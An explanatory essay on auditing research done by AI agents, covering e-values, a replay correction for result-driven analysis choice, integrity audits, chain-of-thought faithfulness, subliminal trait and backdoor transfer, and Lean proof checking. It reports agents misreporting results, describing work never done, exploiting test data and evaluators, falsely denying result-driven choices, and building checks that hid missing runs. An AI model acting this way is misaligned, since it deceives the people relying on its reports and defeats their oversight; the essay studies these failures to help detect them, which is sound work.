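E-values let a tester stop testing at any point. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the claim that there is no effect, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. The tester stakes the whole payout on the next test, so the e-values multiply. Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20, so a tester who stops when the product reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of a false positive.

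Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher. One AI agent derives a testable consequence of a hypothesis, and another runs the test and produces a p-value. The system converts it into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Their published figures correspond to κ = 1/2, which makes e equal to 0.5/√p.

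One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of an immune signal. Huang and colleagues allowed a 10 percent error rate, so the running product of the e-values had to reach 10 for the system to accept the hypothesis. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which is an e-value of 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, an e-value of 5.3, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the system apparently counted it as another 0.5, judging by the final product. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, an e-value of 23, which raised the product to 30.8, and the system accepted the hypothesis.

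Being able to stop at any time reduces the weight of each test. With this formula, a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to pass at the 10 percent level.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, there must be no real effect in any of the tests derived from it. Second, each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, which is why POPPER's design agent sees the names of tables and columns but not the data in them. Third, the decision to stop can depend only on the results so far.

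Huang and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, shuffling columns of data to create cases with no real effect. The nominal error rate was 10 percent, and the actual rates were 10.3, 8.2 and 8.5 percent. The first is slightly above the nominal rate, though well within the variation between runs, and they describe all three as below it. The system detected 58 to 64 percent of the true hypotheses. When they replaced e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, the error rates rose to between 17 and 31 percent.

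The assumptions held only if the agents were good enough. POPPER includes a model that rejects tests with little bearing on the hypothesis, and without it the error rate on two of the benchmarks was 30 percent or more. When Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model from 2024, replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5, the error rate on one benchmark was 78 percent. Huang and colleagues examined failures of the main system and found that the most common cause was misinterpreting a p-value, which accounted for 36 percent. In another 17 percent, the test did not follow from the hypothesis. Current models should make fewer of these mistakes, but the mathematics doesn't protect against them.

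E-values also don't correct for choosing the best of many methods. If a company keeps a running product for each of the 150 rewards and reports the highest, that product has to reach 150 × 20, or 3,000.

### Rerunning the agent

Apart from testing on new data, these remedies must be set up before or during the search. Gunsilius and colleagues offer one that can be applied after the search and needs only the data the agent has already explored.

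To measure the problem, they first simulated 100 trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. They gave the data to four agents, told them that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding", and encouraged them to explore. They also asked the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. The agents reported a significant finding, meaning a p-value of at most 0.05, in 54 to 98 percent of the trials.

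| Agent | Trials with a significant finding | Median number of tests the agent counted | Significant findings it corrected for the number of tests | Corrected value in the report's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The false findings came from the choice of what to test, and the statistical tests themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new simulated data with no effects, the programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time.

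As the table shows, the agents often corrected their own results, but anyone who read only the opening of a report would usually miss the correction. The corrections were also unreliable, because each agent counted the tests it happened to run, and that number depends on the data. On a real dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and its correction raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it repeated the task on random parts of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests.

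Replay instead measures how much the agent's choice depended on the result:

1. Keep the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis, along with the p-value it reported.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, for instance a tenth of the participants at a time, and run the program on each one.
3. Sort the subsamples into favorable ones, where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, and unfavorable ones.
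4. Reset the agent and give it the original prompt with one of the subsamples. Repeat this many times for both groups.
5. Count how often it picks the original analysis again in each group.

In some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the program took to run, so the sorting comes first. The subsamples contain no repeated participants, since an agent might detect duplicates and change its behavior.

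Let a₁ be the share of favorable subsamples on which the agent picks the same analysis, and a₀ the share of unfavorable ones. The selection multiplier, λ, is how much more often the agent picks the analysis when the result looks this good than it does overall:

λ = a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

corrected p-value = p × λ

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀, λ is 1 and the p-value stands.

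Gunsilius and colleagues give an example that can be solved exactly. An agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. If there is no effect, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time. When p is at or below some value u, the agent picks it with average probability 1 − u/2. Dividing this by the overall rate of one half gives λ = 2 − u. Setting u = p and multiplying p by λ gives a corrected p-value of 2p − p². A nominal 5 percent test therefore gives a false positive 9.75 percent of the time when the agent reports the first analysis, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.059.

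They also applied the method to real survey data on whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, with a p-value of 0.0123. In its log, it described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". On replay, it picked the same analysis on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones, which makes λ about 2.4 and the corrected p-value about 0.030. The finding is still significant at the 0.05 level, but the agent was wrong to say that the results hadn't driven its choice.

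### How well replay works and what it costs

In the simulated trials, replay reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98 to 5.1 percent. Gunsilius and colleagues also took data from three published studies and either shuffled the treatment or invented one, so that there was no effect to find. In these data, the rate fell from 97 to 5.9 percent. The rates for individual studies ranged from 0 to 8.8 percent, each based on only 34 datasets.

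The correction also misses some real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79 percent of the time, and replay detected it 49 percent of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99 and 88 percent. Running the agent's chosen analysis on a new dataset of the same size detected the smaller effect 68 percent of the time, so collecting new data is usually better when a company can do it. It would also be cheaper, because these simulations used 240 to 640 replays per result, and 240 replays of Anthropic's April search, which cost $18,000, would cost about $4.3 million. Replay is more useful when the analysis is quick and the data are hard to replace, as with records of how people used a model last year.

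The test also needs the agent to pick its original analysis again reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna never did, so there was no estimate and the test treated the result as not significant. An open-ended request makes it more likely that the agent never repeats its original analysis.

The method also assumes that the agent is about as selective on a small sample as on the full data. This can fail if a competing effect is visible among 2,000 participants and influences the agent's choice, but is lost in the noise among 200. More replays would not fix this. The prompt must also be independent of the data. If a person looked at the first results and asked the agent to try something else, the replays don't account for how that person's choice depended on the data.

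The most important assumption for alignment is what Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". The agent's program must do what the agent says it does, its description of the analysis must be accurate, and it must judge correctly whether a replay matches the original. If an agent claimed a match every time, a₁ and a₀ would both equal 1 and the correction would disappear. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest having a stronger model review the matches if the agent is weak. This guards against mistakes, but a company investigating whether its models are honest should compare the programs themselves, not their descriptions.

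### When only the conclusion changes

Correcting a p-value doesn't help if the agent's conclusion doesn't follow from its numbers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a study of the same immigration question. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had analyzed one dataset and reached very different estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), for 20 runs each. In a second set of 20 runs, they told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

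The estimates hardly changed. The average share that were negative and significant rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for Claude Code, a difference within the margin of error, and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for Codex. But Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt. Codex reached that conclusion in 5 runs, compared with 3 under the neutral prompt.

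A weaker prompt had much less effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents only that they believed immigration reduces support, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4. These increases could be due to chance.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule reported support.

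This can't be the whole explanation. Only 12 runs lacked a rule but 18 reported support, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also reported support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule gives little protection when the agent writes it after being told to find support. In one run, the test called for by the agent's own main specification was not significant, and the agent instead counted how many estimates were in the direction that supported the hypothesis.

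For the coding assistant, the company should therefore write the rule itself before the search starts. The rule might be to adopt the reward only if false reports fall by at least three points in each of four programming languages. Someone who has not read the agent's conclusion can then apply the rule to the numbers.

The study covers one question and two agents, and the instruction to look for support was explicit. Newer models may also respond differently. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on the same topic in which agents played researchers who were for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 analyses gave a significant result in the direction of the assigned view. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. But GPT-6-Luna also reported false findings in 98 percent of the simulated trials, so resistance to one kind of pressure is weak evidence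 of resistance to another.

### Two p-values and two searches

Gunsilius and colleagues also gave several agents the data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported 0.041. On replay, GPT-6-Luna was more likely to choose its analysis when the result looked good, so its multiplier is 1.72, which raises its p-value to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its analysis about 90 percent of the time whether or not the result looked good, so its multiplier is 1.00 and its p-value remains 0.041.

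GPT-6-Luna's result looked clearly stronger until the correction, which depends entirely on how each agent chose its analysis. Even with the data, the program and the reported p-value in hand, we need to know how the agent searched to judge how well the evidence supports the hypothesis. A person's result would need the same correction if they had chosen their analysis in the same way.

Nobody can measure the multiplier for a human researcher. Someone who has seen the full dataset can't forget it, and could hardly repeat a month's work on 240 altered versions without noticing. An agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones can repeat its search, provided the company has kept the exact model, prompt, tools and settings. If the developer has since withdrawn the model, the agent's search is as hard to repeat as a person's.

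## Inspecting the record of how the research was done

To correct for a search, a checker needs facts that the agent's paper may leave out, such as how many versions of the reward the agent tried and which jobs it excluded. The checker can look for them in the code and in the log, which records the agent's messages, the commands it ran and the output it received.

Suppose the paper on the new reward states that false reports fell from 10 percent of all jobs to 6 percent, measured on 1,000 jobs. The log shows that the agent ran the retrained assistant on 1,400 jobs and dropped 400 in which the testing software timed out. If the assistant made false reports on 120 of those 400, its rate over all the jobs is 180 in 1,400, or about 13 percent, which is higher than the original 10 percent. A reader could not discover this from the paper alone.

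### Four faults in two research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan a study, run it and write the paper. They invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method that learns to classify the rows from labeled examples.

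The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and asked each system to pick four. They also listed a best known score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory did not select by difficulty. In 82 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list, although the order changed from run to run. The AI Scientist v2 favored easy datasets. When the list included the scores, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18 percent when the scores were omitted.

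The second was data leakage, here meaning the use of test data while developing a method. Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random, so a method developed without those labels should score at most about 80 or 70 percent. Six of 40 runs scored higher, three of them 100 percent. The code showed that the systems had tested their methods on part of the data, or on new data they had made up, and had not used the test labels during development. Some of the papers did not mention the change of data.

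The third fault is reporting whichever measure looks best. To test for it, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower. Neither system consistently picked the higher one. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but sometimes substituted measures of its own.

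The fourth was running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from a project, ranked them by their training and validation scores, and then reversed the test scores, so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment in 78.5 percent of trials before the reversal and 43.5 percent after it. The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82 to 31.5 percent, and it chose the bottom-ranked experiment, which it had never chosen before, in 49 percent of trials. The systems' design causes this fault by giving the component that chooses between experiments access to the test results.

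### How well an auditor found the faults

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
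|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. Logs and code helped it most in detecting data leakage, probably because the code shows which data a method trains on. They helped least in detecting the use of easy benchmarks, where the paper already names the datasets.

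The experiment may overstate how well the auditor would work in practice, for two reasons. The systems rarely or never leaked data or misused measures on their own, so Luo and colleagues planted these faults by hand and edited the code and logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to spot. The auditor was also given a description of each fault and rules for detecting it, so the results do not show how well it would find a fault nobody had described.

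An accuracy of 74 percent is too low to rely on the auditor alone. If one project in ten has a given fault, a warning from the auditor raises the probability of the fault to only about 22 percent, and a clean verdict lowers it to about 3 percent. A company could reasonably use the auditor to choose which projects a person reads first.

### Newer agents

Both research systems and the auditor are now old, but *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) builds an auditor from two recent models. GLM-5.3 reads a log in segments and proposes violations of research integrity, then GPT-5.6 Sol checks each proposal and searches for violations that GLM-5.3 missed. On 60 logs annotated by 17 AI researchers, the auditor found 83 percent of the violations the researchers had marked, and 87 percent of its findings matched one of theirs.

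Siow and colleagues then applied it to 300 runs by agents using six different models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. It reported violations in all but one run, averaging 13 per run. The most common were misreported results and inflated claims about the contribution, which together made up 58 percent of the violations. On tasks with a score to optimize, 48 percent of runs exploited the test data or the evaluator. Siow and colleagues had deliberately left the test files within reach and told the agents not to use them for development, so locking the files away would have prevented some of this.

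These counts depend heavily on the auditor. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Sol as the second model, the share of marked violations that the auditor found fell by 29 percentage points. A company using Luna would have thought the same runs had far fewer violations.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 it described work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six agents failed on all of theirs. Astra was also the judge, so its own result should be read with some caution. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers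 again. Opus ranked the developers' agents in the same order as Astra had, but passed twice as many papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to their sources. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test because it accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting.

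Their own program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It certifies the number only if slightly different values, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, match less well. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications. But the program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified number is a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct.

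Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, compared the improvements agents claimed in 119 runs with the logged results. Only 16 to 29 percent of the claimed improvements were real. Papers therefore still need to be checked against the work behind them, even with more capable models.

### What a usable record contains

The software that runs the agent should write the record, because an agent's own account of its work can repeat its mistakes. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the script that launched them. It then built a completeness check from the same script, which reported "41/41" runs complete. A comparison with the original plan would have revealed the four missing experiments.

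For the work on the coding assistant, the record would need:

- **Every run**, including the ones that failed or that the agent stopped early. This gives the checker the number of attempts and any results the paper omits.
- **The source of the data.** Each number in the paper should lead to a particular run and file, and each training example to the person or model that wrote it. The record should also list excluded jobs, with the reasons.
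- **A plan with a date before the results**, like the method descriptions that the system froze in Anthropic's August experiment. Lee and colleagues told the agents to provide files of this kind, yet 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.
- **The exact model, agent software, settings and prompts.** In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the ranking of coding agents reversed when they ran on a different model. Without these details nobody can replay the agent's search either.
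- **Human interventions.** An engineer who makes suggestions after seeing early results also shapes the search. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a study that released the agents' instructions word for word and listed the occasions on which people intervened.

The materials study also shows why a success message in a log is weak evidence. In a trial phase, one simulation exited normally after a fatal input error, and a setup program reported successful verification even though it would have supplied the wrong database. After more than a dozen such faults, the researchers made it a rule to judge whether a step had succeeded by the files it produced.

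Most public systems fall far short of this standard. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83 percent released their code but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

A complete record can still be too long to use. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes calling an agent auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. Raw logs don't meet that standard. Reviewers of an earlier AI research system spent hours tracing its code and logs to find out what it had actually optimized.

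In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) save the state of the project at every step and give the scientist an AI auditor that can search the saved states and rerun analyses. People using the auditor reported planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. The auditors also exposed a real fault, the research agent's use of the test set during development. Queen and colleagues could then return to a state saved before the fault, block access to the test set and repeat the affected work.

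### How far to trust an agent's written reasoning

Logs often include the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. In Epoch AI's experiment, this reasoning showed that Fable 5 was repeating its training runs in the hope of getting a better score. But a model can also be influenced by something its reasoning never mentions.

Researchers test for this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that an authority favors a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models often mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one comparison still found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning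 training, though it used only one kind of hint.

A second test is to cut the reasoning short or insert an error. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on what it wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. At other times it can be "performative", continuing long after the model has reached an answer.

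This suggests that a checker can trust the reasoning recorded during a long piece of debugging more than a stated reason for preferring one finished result to another, because a model can choose between finished results without writing anything down. GPT-6-Luna's log stated that results had not driven its choice of analysis, and Gunsilius and colleagues could show that this was false only by replaying the agent.

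Silence about a fault is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an agent dropped the timed-out jobs because doing so improved the score. If an agent with this motive would mention it 20 percent of the time, and an agent without it never would, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 26 percent. If an agent with the motive would mention it 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to 4 percent. An admission is strong evidence in both cases, so the reasoning is worth searching for admissions, but finding none should add little trust in the agent.

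Shi and colleagues build this caution into their scoring, which lets an agent state a hypothesis in words but counts only the results of executed actions as evidence for or against it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect unfaithful reasoning by translating a model's internal activity into words as the model writes. This could eventually help, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside checkers often lack.

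### Training data that look harmless

A checker can read the entire record and still miss the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output appears unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model, which never sees the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may say "cat" far more often than before training.

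*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. Learning to imitate those numbers pushes the student in the same direction, so it also favors cats. The direction is partly specific to each model, so the effect is weaker when the teacher and student are different models.

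Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed through number sequences largely only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Later experiments found some transfer without a shared base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student, from a different model family, did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and sizes. Ordinary text may carry traits between families more easily than numbers do, which matters because most training data for alignment are text.

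Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. When they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged, transfer was strongest with a medium-sized addition. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under that prompt and 13 percent with no system prompt.

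More serious traits can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows this for a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) and for a tendency to hack when working as an agent, though the results were sensitive to the setup. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images.

An agent working on the coding assistant might well have a model write thousands of examples of honest reports. If that model tends to report tests it never ran, the examples could pass on the tendency even if every one of them is accurate. A checker cannot see the relevant pattern by reading the examples, so knowing which model wrote them helps predict what a model trained on them will learn, even though it learns only from the examples.

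The best response is to test the trained model. The company could train one copy of the assistant on the examples and another on examples of the same tasks written by an unrelated model, then compare the two. The comparison should include faults that the examples never mention, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a trait in the teacher can affect other traits in the student. It should also use the system prompt from training, because testing Nief and colleagues' student without that prompt would have missed most of its new preference for wolves.

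### Whether people should meet the same standard

A defender of AI research could reply that human research has rarely met this standard. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a survey that documented data leakage in about 300 papers across 17 fields, and a meta-analysis in which 45 percent of MRI studies had procedures consistent with leakage. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a program that recomputed roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes an audit that found many statistical errors in physiology and pharmacology papers from two periods, with little sign of improvement between them.

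The reply is fair but limited. None of the 2026 audits of agents applied the same checks to the working records of human projects, so the audits can't show that agents misreport more often than people do.

There are still good reasons to ask for fuller records from agents than from people. Software can easily log an agent's work, whereas recording everything a person does would be intrusive and would still miss most of their thinking. Colleagues can also question a person about an odd result months later. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that failed replications and retractions correct human science slowly, and that an AI system can test thousands of hypotheses before any such correction arrives.

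A company should ask people and agents for the same basic facts, including the number of attempts, the exclusions, the sources of the data and the original plan. It should also require the full log from agents, since they can easily supply it. If a person or an agent cannot provide the basic facts, the company should repeat the experiment on new data before relying on the result.

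## Checking a proof written by an AI

The record of an experiment matters because luck and selection can produce a good score. If 10,000 versions of the new reward had failed, for example, there would be little reason to believe in one that passed. But if an agent fails 10,000 times to prove a theorem and then succeeds, the failures don't weaken the proof, because its validity doesn't depend on luck. Everything that supports the theorem is in the proof, so once someone has checked it, facts about its author add almost no evidence about whether the theorem is true.

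Ioannidis's formula gives the same result in numbers. Suppose that one in a hundred of an agent's conjectures is true, that the agent can prove 80 percent of the true ones, and that the checker accepts one in a million of the false ones. Then about 99.99 percent of the accepted conjectures are true, even though most of the agent's conjectures are false, because the checker accepts so few of the false ones.

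### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are far too many steps to do this by hand, so mathematicians use software, most often a system named Lean. It works roughly like this:

1. A person or an AI writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
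2. A person or an AI writes a proof, usually with commands that stand for many small steps.
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete list of inferences.
4. A small program, the kernel, checks that every inference follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. A single bad step means rejection.

Suppose a proof contains the line "n is even" and uses an earlier theorem that the square of any even number is even. Before accepting that n² is even, the kernel checks that the line matches the theorem's condition exactly. It does this regardless of who wrote the proof, so faults in the models and programs that helped write it don't make the check less reliable.

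Lean users share Mathlib, a library of checked mathematics with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors. AI has greatly increased the scale of the work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

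### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean.

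*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after it came out. The communities applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide that a mathematicians' blog had published eight days before the proof.

- The formal statement has to be correct. Alpöge used the one in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
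- The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code has to prove that statement and no other. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved.
- The proof has to be valid. Several kernels, in different programming languages, accepted it. They read an exported copy that contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

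The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted them all, and that nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Having only the agent's summary would be worrying, but Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others also ran checks of their own.

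On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which they had rewritten with Claude. Rubinstein found that it proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The Waterloo computers did not allow the isolated environment that normally protects such a run, but Sutherland used one in his runs and got the same result.

People can be certain that the theorem is true before they understand why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions in classical terms and does not prove any of them outright. The Lean code contains a full proof, but a readable account was still unfinished.

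### What the kernel leaves to people

A kernel shows that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to examine four other things:

- whether the statement means what its author intended
- whether the definitions it uses are right
- which axioms the proof assumes
- whether the checking software works

A formal statement can be true without being the intended one. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version is "for every n, there is a prime p such that p > n and p + 2 is prime." Suppose an agent writes "for every n, there is a prime p such that if p > n, then p + 2 is prime." Choosing p = 3 proves this for every n. If n is below 3, then p + 2 is 5, which is prime. If n is 3 or more, then p is not greater than n, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would rightly accept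 this proof, but it does not prove the twin prime conjecture.

Something similar happened with problem 728 in a public database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains that the problem was trivial as written because it left out an upper limit on a + b. For example, if a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, and the other conditions hold for any ε below 1 once n is large. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI's first solution settled one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear that this was the intended version. After people on the site's forum agreed on what the problem was, GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument to cover it.

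A mistake that makes a statement false is usually easier to notice, because nobody can prove the statement. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. But an agent might disprove the faulty version and report that it has refuted the theorem.

The definitions can be much longer than the statement. Another AI company, Axiom, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Xena thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is decent evidence, since wrong definitions would often make the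 theorem false, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the Riemann statement.

The code may also prove less than the paper that comes with it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

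Software can do most of the axiom checking. Lean lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry", or declare a new axiom, which could be the result to be proved. But it also lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Comparator, a tool for checking proofs whose author may be cheating. It rejects a proof that adds an axiom, changes a definition in the statement, or proves a theorem that only resembles the right one. An author can also switch off Lean's kernel while compiling, so Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

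### When the checking software has a bug

The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, written with AI assistance, that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted.

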